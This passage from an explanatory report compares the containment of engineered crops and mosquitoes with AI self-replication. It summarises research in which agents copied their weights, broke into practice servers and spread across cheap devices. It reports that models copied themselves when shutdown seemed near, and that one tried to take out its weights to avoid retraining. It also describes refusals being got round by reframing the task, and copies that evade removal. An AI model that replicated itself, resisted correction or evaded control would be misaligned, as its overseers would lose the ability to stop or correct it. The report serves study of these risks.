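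The EPA has also tried to slow evolution, in this case of the pest rather than the product. Bt crops, mainly maize and cotton, carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for proteins that kill certain insects. Resistant insects survive and breed, so every field of Bt crops favours resistance. According to *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins*, the EPA will not register a Bt crop without a plan to delay resistance. The usual plan combines a high dose of the protein with a refuge, an area of plants that do not make it.

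Suppose that resistance comes from one gene variant, r, and that an insect needs two copies of r to survive on the crop. An insect with one copy still dies if the plant makes enough of the protein. The refuge then works in four steps:

1. On the Bt crop, only the very few insects with two copies of r survive.
2. In the refuge, large numbers of ordinary insects survive, because nothing there selects against them.
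3. The resistant insects mostly mate with ordinary ones, simply because there are so many more of those.
4. Their offspring carry only one copy of r and die if they feed on the Bt crop.

The effect can be strong. In a hypothetical population of 10 million insects where one gene copy in 1,000 is r, only about 10 insects carry two copies. If every field is planted with Bt crops, only those 10 survive, and the whole next generation is resistant. If a fifth of the land is refuge, about eight resistant insects survive on the crop alongside 2 million insects from the refuge. After they mate at random, the frequency of r rises only from 0.001 to 0.001004.

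Resistance spreads much faster if one copy of r is enough to survive. With the same 20 per cent refuge, r becomes about five times as common in a single generation, and with a 5 per cent refuge, about 19 times as common. The size of the refuge therefore matters most when the dose is too low to kill insects that carry one copy. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* says in its title that refuges can help even then, and calls them the primary strategy for delaying resistance.

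A farmer who plants a refuge accepts more insect damage on that land, while neighbours share the benefit of slower resistance. The two firms in the previous section have the same problem on a larger scale. The EPA also relies on seed companies to put the rule into their contracts and to check on their own customers. The industry's own surveys found that about one in four American growers of Bt maize broke at least one refuge requirement in 2008. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) describes compliance in Brazil as variable and calls for better refuge implementation in India, where most growers have small farms. It gives more credit to Australia, where cotton growers follow a coordinated plan that also restricts planting dates and requires them to till the soil to kill pupae. Yan works for the seed company Syngenta.

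Insect resistance to Bt crops has spread nonetheless. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* examined 73 cases from the crops' first 25 years, each case being one pest's response to one Bt protein in one country. The number of cases of practical resistance, meaning resistance strong enough to reduce pest control in the field, rose from three in 2005 to 26 by 2020. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at no fewer than 35, in 11 species and eight countries. Two of the worst cases are the pink bollworm in India and the western corn rootworm in the United States. Each now resists every Bt protein in the crops sold to control it, according to Inf'OGM's *25 years later, insecticidal GMOs face insect resistance*.

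Seed companies have responded by putting several proteins into one plant, including a newer one called Vip3Aa. Wang and colleagues tested such mixtures on corn earworms that already resisted three proteins. At the higher dose, nine of 64 larvae survived all three together, compared with about 40 predicted from tests of each protein alone. Mixtures may delay resistance, but a pest in Brazil has already developed practical resistance to Vip3Aa.

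The 47 cases without practical resistance by 2020 show that resistance isn't inevitable on this timescale, though some of those pests may have been slow to adapt for other reasons. The rule probably delayed resistance where farmers followed it and the dose was high, but it could not ensure both conditions everywhere.

### Mosquitoes that limit their own spread

Oxitec, a British company, sells mosquitoes with an engineered gene that should die out. It releases male *Aedes aegypti*, which do not bite, to reduce the population that spreads dengue. In the current strain, the gene kills female offspring before they become adults. Oxitec switches the gene off in its own breeding stock with tetracycline, the same antibiotic that the inventors of sterile seed proposed as their switch.

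A released male carries two copies of the gene. All of his offspring inherit one copy, which kills the daughters but not the sons. Each son passes the gene to half of his offspring, and the daughters who inherit it die. In a population of steady size, a male leaves one surviving son on average, so a son with the gene leaves an average of half a son who carries it. R is therefore about 0.5, and the gene fades within a few generations unless the company releases more males.

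Oxitec's researchers reported that releases in the Brazilian city of Indaiatuba reduced the local *Aedes aegypti* population by as much as 96 per cent. In 2020 the EPA allowed a trial in Florida, but required Oxitec to keep releases at least 500 metres from sewage works, citrus groves and livestock farms, where mosquitoes might find enough tetracycline to keep the females alive. Oxitec also had to keep trapping until it had found no engineered mosquitoes for ten weeks, and the agency could cancel the permit. After the first releases in the Florida Keys in 2021, the company said that every female with the gene had died before adulthood and that the gene had disappeared within about three months. The trial was too small to show whether the releases would reduce dengue.

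An earlier Oxitec strain was supposed to kill offspring of both sexes, but a few survived. When that happens, the lethal gene can disappear while harmless genes from the same animal remain. In 2019 outside researchers reported that other parts of the strain's DNA had passed into mosquitoes in Jacobina, Brazil. Oxitec disputed the interpretation, and the journal published an expression of concern about the paper.

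Containment happens to serve the owner's interest here, because a town must keep buying males for as long as it wants fewer mosquitoes. Nobody wants to save mosquitoes for the next season the way farmers save seed.

### How often containment failed

GAO counted six unauthorised releases into the American food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. Outside testing found four of them, the developer found one, and a USDA inspection found one. The Congressional Research Service (2009) gives USDA's count of about 16 major cases of non-compliance since 1995.

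Smaller failures were more common. Between January 2003 and August 2007, USDA recorded 712 actual or possible violations under 6,983 authorisations (permits and notifications). Of these violations, 98 pointed to a possible release into the environment, or about 1.4 for every 100 authorisations. This rate is rough, since one authorisation can cover many sites and one incident can involve several violations. Most of the reports came from the developers themselves. Inspectors found problems at only 2 to 4 per cent of the trials they visited, but their inspections consisted of checking records, looking at the fields and interviewing people. They did not routinely test nearby plants for the engineered genes, because the department lacked the resources.

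Inspection did work once in a case that could have been serious. In 2002 USDA inspectors found maize growing among soybeans. The company Prodigene had engineered the maize to make a protein for a pig vaccine. The soybeans were harvested before anyone had removed the maize, and the crop went to a grain elevator that held 500,000 bushels of soybeans. USDA had all the soybeans destroyed before sale. Prodigene paid a $250,000 fine and the cost of the destruction, put $1 million into a fund for future clean-ups, and accepted outside audits. It had another incident in 2004 and eventually agreed never to apply for a field trial again.

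The known harm was mainly commercial. Federal agencies found no damage to health from any of the six releases, and most of the losses arose because buyers refused the crop. But in 2008 the agencies had no coordinated programme to monitor the effects of engineered crops after approval, so slow ecological changes could have gone unnoticed. Pests' resistance to Bt is also a biological loss, even though farmers experience it as a financial one, because everyone who grew the crop benefited from the pests' susceptibility.

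### What carries over to software

The crop escapes unfolded slowly. LL601 went unnoticed for about five years after its last known planting beside Cheniere, and the bentgrass in Malheur County went undiscovered for seven. At the invented R of 1.1 used earlier, a plant with one generation a year only doubles its numbers in seven years, but a program with a generation of one hour would multiply about nine-million-fold in a week, if it could find enough machines. Regulators who rely on outsiders happening to find an escape, as they did with StarLink, would be far too late.

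Software needs a computer to run, which helps regulators. Seed can grow in a canal that nobody watches, but a computer has an owner and a power supply, and someone can switch it off. Breyer and Zeckhauser's comparison with radioactive material fits large computers better than it fits seeds, since few firms make the specialised chips and the biggest installations are hard to hide. The comparison doesn't help with a small worm that runs on any laptop.

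The EPA's demand for a detection test would also suit self-replicating programs well. A developer could supply a way to recognise its program before releasing it. Exact copies of a file are easy to identify, although altered copies are not.

The mild ecological record is a poor guide to the harm escaped software could do. Maize in the wrong field grew like any other maize, and at worst most people lost a sale. An escaped program could read files, send messages or spend money on the machines it reached, so the harm would depend on what its owner had built it to do.

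## Can AI systems copy themselves, and does anyone sell ones that do?

AI systems can copy themselves if a researcher tells them to and supplies a suitable machine for the copy. Several did so in tests in 2025, and in 2026 some first broke into the machine that would hold the copy. None of these tests produced a population that survived outside a laboratory. A few projects have designed agents that pay for their own computers and create new agents, but these designs aren't evidence that any agent has earned enough to do so.

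### What an AI agent has to copy

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. The harness is a program that passes text to the model, carries out the commands the model writes and reports back the results. An agent that installs both parts on another machine and starts them there has made a complete copy of itself. The weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, which makes them awkward to move.

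If the model runs on a company's servers, as GPT and Claude do, the agent can normally copy only the harness. The copy still sends its requests to the company's model, and both agents stop working if the company cuts off their access. Researchers who want to test complete replication therefore use open-weight models.

Agents normally copy their weights without regard to the content, as von Neumann's copier duplicates the tape. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, a tiny model with about 1.2 million parameters that writes out its offspring's code itself and sometimes makes heritable mistakes.

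### Copying with the login supplied

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 systems for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each combined the same harness with a different open-weight model. The researchers asked each system to replicate itself as a new running instance and gave it the login for the destination, a container, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. The original system ran in another container on the same physical server, and the destination already had a suitable graphics chip.

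The system had to work out the rest, requesting the container, moving its files there, installing whatever was missing, and starting the model and then the harness. The researchers made this a little harder by leaving some necessary software off the list of requirements. After each trial, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded seven times. A system built on a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Systems whose models scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often.

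Ten trials give only a rough measure of a system's success rate. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 89 per cent. Some of the 21 systems that scored zero may also have been able to copy themselves, since a system that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. None of the models is newer than January 2025, and later ones are much better at this kind of work.

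It is harder to say how much the task proves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* replied to a similar claim in an earlier paper by the same team. It said the work fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set out by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but credited the system with copying its weights and harness and adjusting its plan after errors. That assessment seems fair, since the systems replicated in this report's sense, but the researchers had provided nearly everything in what Zuse would have called the frame.

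### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) is a suite of 86 tasks in 20 groups from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It splits replication into four areas: obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running for long periods.

The models did best at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the website of a firm that rents it out. They had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving quickly.

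One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7 per cent chance on each attempt has an even chance of solving the task. Such a low success rate may be enough for an agent that can keep trying, but not for one that gets caught after its first mistake.

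*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's measured success rate on replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI tests components of replication separately, so a model would not necessarily complete the whole process 60 per cent of the time. In a hypothetical case where replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also cautions that a model that succeeded on every component might still be unable to combine them.

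### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole copying process without giving the agent a login. They told the agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. The researchers had built the server as a practice target, with a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit.

| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
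|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Only the Qwen results count as self-replication, because Claude and GPT couldn't reach their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore shows that Claude was good at breaking into a practice server and setting up another company's model.

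It does suggest what open-weight models may soon be able to do, because the newer models were much better at setting up a working copy after breaking into the server. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 runs and produced a working copy in 29.

The refusals matter less than they appear to in the table. Qwen often refused on the grounds that the access was unauthorised, but the researchers could get round this by calling the task a competition or a safety test. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

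Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the American copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all within 2 hours 41 minutes. They stopped the chain there. In more controlled runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 per cent for the second link and 6 per cent for the third.

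Even these low rates could be enough for growth. If each attempt works with probability p, and a copy gets n attempts before somebody removes it, then

R = n × p

With a success rate of 6 per cent, R passes 1 once a copy gets 17 attempts; with 33 per cent, a copy needs four. If refusals count as failures, the rate for the third link falls to about 1.4 per cent (6 of 421 runs), and a copy would need 71 attempts. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts of that length would fit into a day. Air and colleagues cite an industry figure of ten days for the median time companies take to notice an intruder.

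The calculation assumes a plentiful supply of machines as weak as the ones in the test, each with a powerful graphics chip. Critics have objected to this assumption. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in The Guardian, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He valued the research but expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Another specialist, Watkins, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, because hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored network would attract attention.

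Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. They also named the machine to attack in the instruction. They didn't test finding suitable machines on the open internet, which they think would probably be the main obstacle.

On file size, they reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning, so the traffic may not look odd. The copies also used several transfer methods and different settings. In some cases, the agent found that it could download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of sending them from one machine to the next. This reply is strongest for companies that already run AI models. It is weak for an office network, where a 119-gigabyte download to a machine that has never run a model ought to stand out.

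### Small models on household devices

Smaller models would avoid some of these obstacles. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by two of its researchers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as ovens and television boxes. This claim is based on several separate experiments.

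One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them, because no single box had enough memory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the setup worked, though slowly. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes. The researchers divided the model themselves, so this wasn't self-replication.

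In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters set up a different small model on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. An ordinary worm can do this only if its author has prepared it for each type of machine.

In the test that came closest to replication, the researchers configured eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. They put an AI worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

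According to Wallstreetcn, however, GLM-5.2 installed a separate 8-billion-parameter model rather than itself. As with Claude in the Palisade test, a capable model copied a less capable one. Small models could spread on their own only if they could do the copying themselves.

Zhou and Freeman expect this by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They also found that small models did better when earlier copies left them notes, which raised success at the set-up task from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. Their forecast extends a trend, and they did not demonstrate that a small model can complete the cycle. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have said the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he does.

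The researchers expect such a population to double every few days. If it doubled every three days (an invented figure within that range), one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had no AI model, reached roughly that size. Two million television boxes in groups of 15 could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, but Wallstreetcn reports that their combined output would match only about 40 high-end data-centre chips.

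Self-replicating software could do damage even if it isn't intelligent. In 2016 a network of hijacked routers and cameras called Mirai, which had no AI, knocked Amazon, Reddit and other large sites offline for many users.

### What critics say about the Anthropic study

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer gave three reasons: the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right about the set-up, and Zhou and Freeman call their own tests simplified. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. But the lack of passwords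 doesn't explain away the result, because the study mainly tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware, and removing the passwords didn't make that part easier.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote an analysis of Mirai, expects self-replicating models to arrive eventually. But he told Engadget that "self-replicating" is a poor description of the model in this study, which is split across many machines, because no machine receives a full copy. He thinks a real attack would more likely put a small coordinating program on each device and take instructions from elsewhere in the network.

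This matters for control, since defenders could cut off those instructions if they came from a few places. It is less persuasive as a point about definitions. If 15 boxes together run a model that sets up another working group of 15, the group has replicated even though no single box has, just as an animal can reproduce without each of its cells carrying out reproduction. Anthropic hasn't shown a group doing this, and Bailey's description is accurate for the experiments so far.

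Bailey also says that adapting to different devices isn't new. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but each new type of chip required some human work. AI might automate that work, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. Overall, he thinks AI will change the costs of attack and defence but won't create a new kind of attack. Even if he is right, the change could still be worrying, because cheaper labour lets a small group run a large operation.

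Engadget suggests the study may have been marketing, as Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies worry about one another's recklessness. Either way, Anthropic has something to gain from a warning about open-weight models that compete with its own. Others can check the trial results by repeating the experiment. The end-of-2026 forecast deserves more suspicion, though it will soon prove right or wrong.

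### Copying without instructions

All the success rates so far come from systems that researchers told to replicate or spread. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models became much better at the task.

Under some conditions, models have copied themselves, or tried to, without a direct request. The Fudan team reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the Palisade paper summarises, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and the work put them under pressure. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried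 to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without those documents.

Researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. That frequency matters less for a commercial replicator, because an owner who wants more copies can build the instruction into the product.

### Agents that pay for their own offspring

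Ordinary commercial agents don't replicate in this way, because a customer or the firm starts each one. The projects that come closest to selling a replicator give an agent its own money, often in cryptocurrency, which a program can hold and spend without a bank account.

On Spore.fun, each agent issues a token, a tradable digital asset. An agent whose token reaches a set value produces offspring with changed traits, and the system shuts down agents that fail. An agent's R therefore depends on what buyers will pay for its token. They may pay because the agent does something useful, or because they expect to resell the token at a higher price. An agent that is good at attracting attention could therefore have many offspring without providing any service.

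In Conway Research's Automaton, which appeared in 2026, an agent pays for its own computing and stops when it can no longer pay. If it has enough money, it can fund an offspring, which it doesn't control afterwards. Neither the founder nor a customer has to approve each copy. Automaton is much closer to a product that reproduces after the sale, like seed, than to the agents that firms normally rent out.

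These rules describe how the agents are supposed to support themselves, but they don't show that any agent has done so. To show that, the projects would need accounts that separate customers' payments from money supplied by founders and speculators, and offspring that covered their own costs and had offspring in turn. An agent's wallet balance proves very little, because gifts raise it just as sales do. The number of offspring also proves very little if somebody outside the population paid to start them.

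Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, report numbers from a simulation that ran the real program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for rented servers. Each program rents a server, shares media files from it and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it decides whether to renew the lease, start a child program or, before it expires, send its money to a healthier server.

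With €10,000 and no income, the population grew to 33 servers, spent about €65 a day, and ran out of money on day 153. With a simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. So the copying and paying can work without a person or much intelligence. The researchers supplied the income themselves, so the simulation didn't test whether real people would pay for the service.

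These agents need money to run and reproduce, as Moore's artificial plants needed sunlight. In an invented example, an agent that earns $12 a day and spends $10 can save $60 in 30 days, enough to start a copy. If its income falls to $9 a day, it will eventually run out of money and shut down. R stays above 1 only while customers are willing to spend enough more to support another agent.

Yet such a population could grow larger than a profit-seeking firm would allow. In the earlier invented example, the nth copy added 100 − n/10 dollars to the firm's earnings, and the firm stopped at 1,000 copies, where another copy would add nothing. Now suppose that each agent keeps its own money and that all of them share the same market equally. With N agents, each earns about

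100 − N/20 dollars

after running costs. At 1,000 agents that is still $50 each, so they can afford more offspring. Growth stops only at about 2,000, where nobody earns anything. If each agent also does $40 of expected harm to outsiders, the total harm is $80,000, twice what the firm would cause. As with rival firms, no agent has a reason to count the income that its offspring take from the others.

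### Who owns such an agent, and who could stop it

The founder is the obvious person to ask to stop the agents, having written the code and chosen the rules for reproduction, and perhaps earns a fee when people use the system. Stopping them may be simple if the founder runs the servers or keeps a master key. But if the founder has published the code and each offspring has its own wallet and rented machine, shutting down the company's website may not affect the agents, and the founder would be no more able to recall the copies than Scotts was to recall its bentgrass.

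The computing host has more direct power because it owns the machine. It can easily stop a copy by ending the lease, deleting the files or turning off the electricity, and it doesn't need to own any rights in the agent. But a host sees only its own customers, and may not know that one of them is a program. An agent with money can also rent from several hosts, and stopping all its copies requires many hosts to recognise them at roughly the same time.

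The company that supplies an agent's language model may be able to stop its copies from working. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source system in which a few text files define the agent and an outside language model generates its responses. Copying those files is far easier than moving 100 gigabytes of model weights, so this kind of agent could spread sooner. But it depends on outside resources. If every copy sends its requests to one company, that company could refuse them all, provided that it could tell them from its ordinary customers' requests. It would lose that power if the agents switched to open-weight models on machines they rented themselves.

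Token holders resemble owners in that they have paid for something and profit if the agent does well. On Spore.fun they also influence which agents reproduce, because the tokens' value determines this. Selling a token might lower an agent's chances of having offspring, but a holder who dislikes what the agent is doing can't necessarily order it to stop. A thousand holders would also have to agree to stop it, and those making money might not want to.

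Finally, open-weight models on hijacked televisions would have no customer, no lease and no supplier to cut them off. The owner of each television could unplug it, but probably wouldn't know there was a reason to. An agent with its own wallet would still depend on a host, because it must keep paying for a computer and the host could refuse any payment.

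## What changes when the copies can evolve?

Even if an owner knows how its product behaves today, the product's descendants may behave differently. The earlier calculations of R treated all copies as identical. If copies differ and pass on their differences, the kinds with the highest R make up a larger share of the population each generation. The average R then rises even though nobody has redesigned the product.

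### Which AI systems meet the conditions for selection

An evolvable system, as defined earlier, meets the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, inheritance and unequal spread (some kinds have a higher R than others). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software.

Most of the AI systems that copied themselves in tests lack the variation that evolution requires. When an agent copies its weights, the new file is identical to the old one, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that such a system multiplies without evolving. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say the same of most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but have no source of new variants.

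The weights are only part of an agent, however. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists other parts that could change and persist from one copy to the next, including prompts, memories, tools and code. For example, later copies of Zhou and Freeman's small models inherited helpful notes from earlier ones. Nobody has yet shown one lineage of notes spreading at the expense of another.

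Commercial AI models loosely meet all three conditions. Many versions exist, new ones build on old ones, and some sell better than others. But people do the copying, as they do with web browsers or cars. Under the project's rules, Spore.fun's agents come closer to meeting the conditions strictly, but those rules don't show that any useful trait has spread among them.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

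The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people don't have to lose control of copying for selection to become dangerous. In his view, competition between companies, or between armed forces, could be enough. The argument has five premises:

1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ, because a bank, an army and a private user want different things from them.
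2. New agents will resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs and data, and agents may imitate or build other agents.
3. Some kinds will spread faster than others, because customers drop poor products and competitors imitate good ones.
4. Selfish agents will tend to spread fastest.
5. Competition will weaken the safety measures that might have stopped them. A firm whose agents have worked for months without a correction will stop checking them to save money, and firms that keep checking will fall behind.

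Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build agents that are not. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any malice, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

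Ordinary software already satisfies the premises about variation, inheritance and unequal spread, so the argument depends on the last two. To support the claim about selfishness, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it should achieve more for its owner, but only if breaking the law earns more than it costs in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. That is most likely when the victims are strangers who can't trace the harm to its source.

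The earlier example of a firm that paid for better containment and lost out to a cheaper rival gives the claim about competition some support, but the claim doesn't always hold. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete for passengers and flying has become much safer. They credit regulation and better engineering as well as passengers' preferences. Passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on board if the aircraft crashes, whereas a customer who rents an AI agent has much less reason to care about harm the agent does to somebody else.

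### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published a warning in the journal PNAS. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two ways in which AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment, and no one chooses the criteria. Tierra, the 1990 system in which parasitic programs appeared, is an ecosystem in this sense, although it ran inside a closed computer.

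Which scenario applies isn't always obvious. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller and colleagues regard such methods as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. He disagrees, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right under the definition just given, and the system fits the breeder scenario even though the breeding is automated.

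Müller and colleagues think that even breeding could go wrong with AI, because firms select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape control. People have bred animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect a farmer's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that ability brings a desire to escape, but it is less reassuring about agents. A chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that gets better at operating computers also gets better at the steps of replication, and its owner may tell it to replicate.

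A replicator does not have to be intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no brain. *Robot Evolution* (2021) similarly argued that physical robots with only an animal's intelligence might do serious harm if they cooperated in large numbers, as ants and wasps do.

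The institute's summary adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient replicator will "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive. This is too strong as a general prediction, because a population stops growing when its R falls to 1, which might happen while it is still using only idle televisions. Müller and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that the danger doesn't depend on AI reaching human-level intelligence, since Kimwolf and Mirai had no AI.

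### What imperfect control selects for

For anyone who wants to limit copying, the most important claim in the PNAS paper is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and Bt crops have selected for resistant insects.

Suppose somebody is trying to remove an invented population of 1,000,000 copies. Ten of them can evade removal, and their offspring inherit this ability. Ordinary copies have an R of 0.5 and evaders have an R of 1.5. After g generations there are

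999,990 × 0.5^g ordinary copies and 10 × 1.5^g evaders.

| Generation | Ordinary copies | Evaders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 76 | 31,326 |
| 10 | 977 | 577 | 1,553 |
| 15 | 31 | 4,379 | 4,409 |
| 20 | 1 | 33,253 | 33,254 |
| 30 | 0 | 1,917,511 | 1,917,511 |

The total population falls for 11 generations, to a low of about 1,350, so anyone who looked only at the total would think the removal was working. By then, evaders already outnumber ordinary copies. The population grows in every later generation, and the removal method, which once worked on nearly every copy, now works on almost none.

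Removal doesn't make the evaders multiply faster in this example. If nobody removed any copies and every copy had an R of 1.5, there would still be 33,253 evaders after 20 generations, along with about 3.3 billion ordinary copies. So imperfect control changes the make-up of the population but can still be far better than no control. It would increase the number of evaders only if the copies competed for the same machines, because removing ordinary copies would then make room for evaders.

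The outcome also depends on whether the evaders' R is above 1. If it is 0.9, the ten evaders produce only about 90 more copies before they die out. Selection still raises their share of the population in every generation, even as the whole population shrinks toward extinction. The institute's summary says that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". In this example, control can be incomplete as long as removal keeps even the best evaders' R below 1. But if the copies can keep changing, a small improvement could raise an R of 0.9 above 1.

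New evaders can appear even if the population had none at the start. A million ordinary copies with an R of 0.5 make about another million before they die out. If one new copy in 100,000 is an evader, about ten of those new copies will be evaders. If the rate is one in 100 million, the chance of getting even one is about 1 per cent. A population that copies itself exactly is therefore much easier to eradicate.

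When there are very few evaders, they can also die out by chance. If the number of copies each one makes varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), the line of a single evader with an R of 1.5 has a 42 per cent chance of dying out. With ten evaders, the chance that every line dies out is only about 1 in 6,000, which is a reason to find them early.

The example also unrealistically assumes that the defenders never change their method. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses rewrite parts of their own code to avoid detection, but defenders update their tools, and neither side has won in decades. He accepts that evolving AI systems would be very hard to eliminate once they were loose, and notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that people have rarely eradicated an infectious disease, with smallpox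 as his one example. But he doesn't expect the end of humanity, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Drug-resistant bacteria haven't wiped out humanity either, but they kill many people, so limits on replication could be worthwhile even if he is right.

New variants might also spread faster than they do in animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares an AI system that finds and adopts useful code with bacteria that take resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A program that could do this wouldn't need a chance mutation to gain a useful trait. If one line of copies found a way past a defence, other lines could adopt it without being descended from the first.

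### Is AI development more like breeding dogs?

In their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders who wanted gentle dogs kept aggressive ones from reproducing, while those who wanted fighting dogs bred the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that firms and regulators can likewise choose obedient AI systems and discard dangerous ones.

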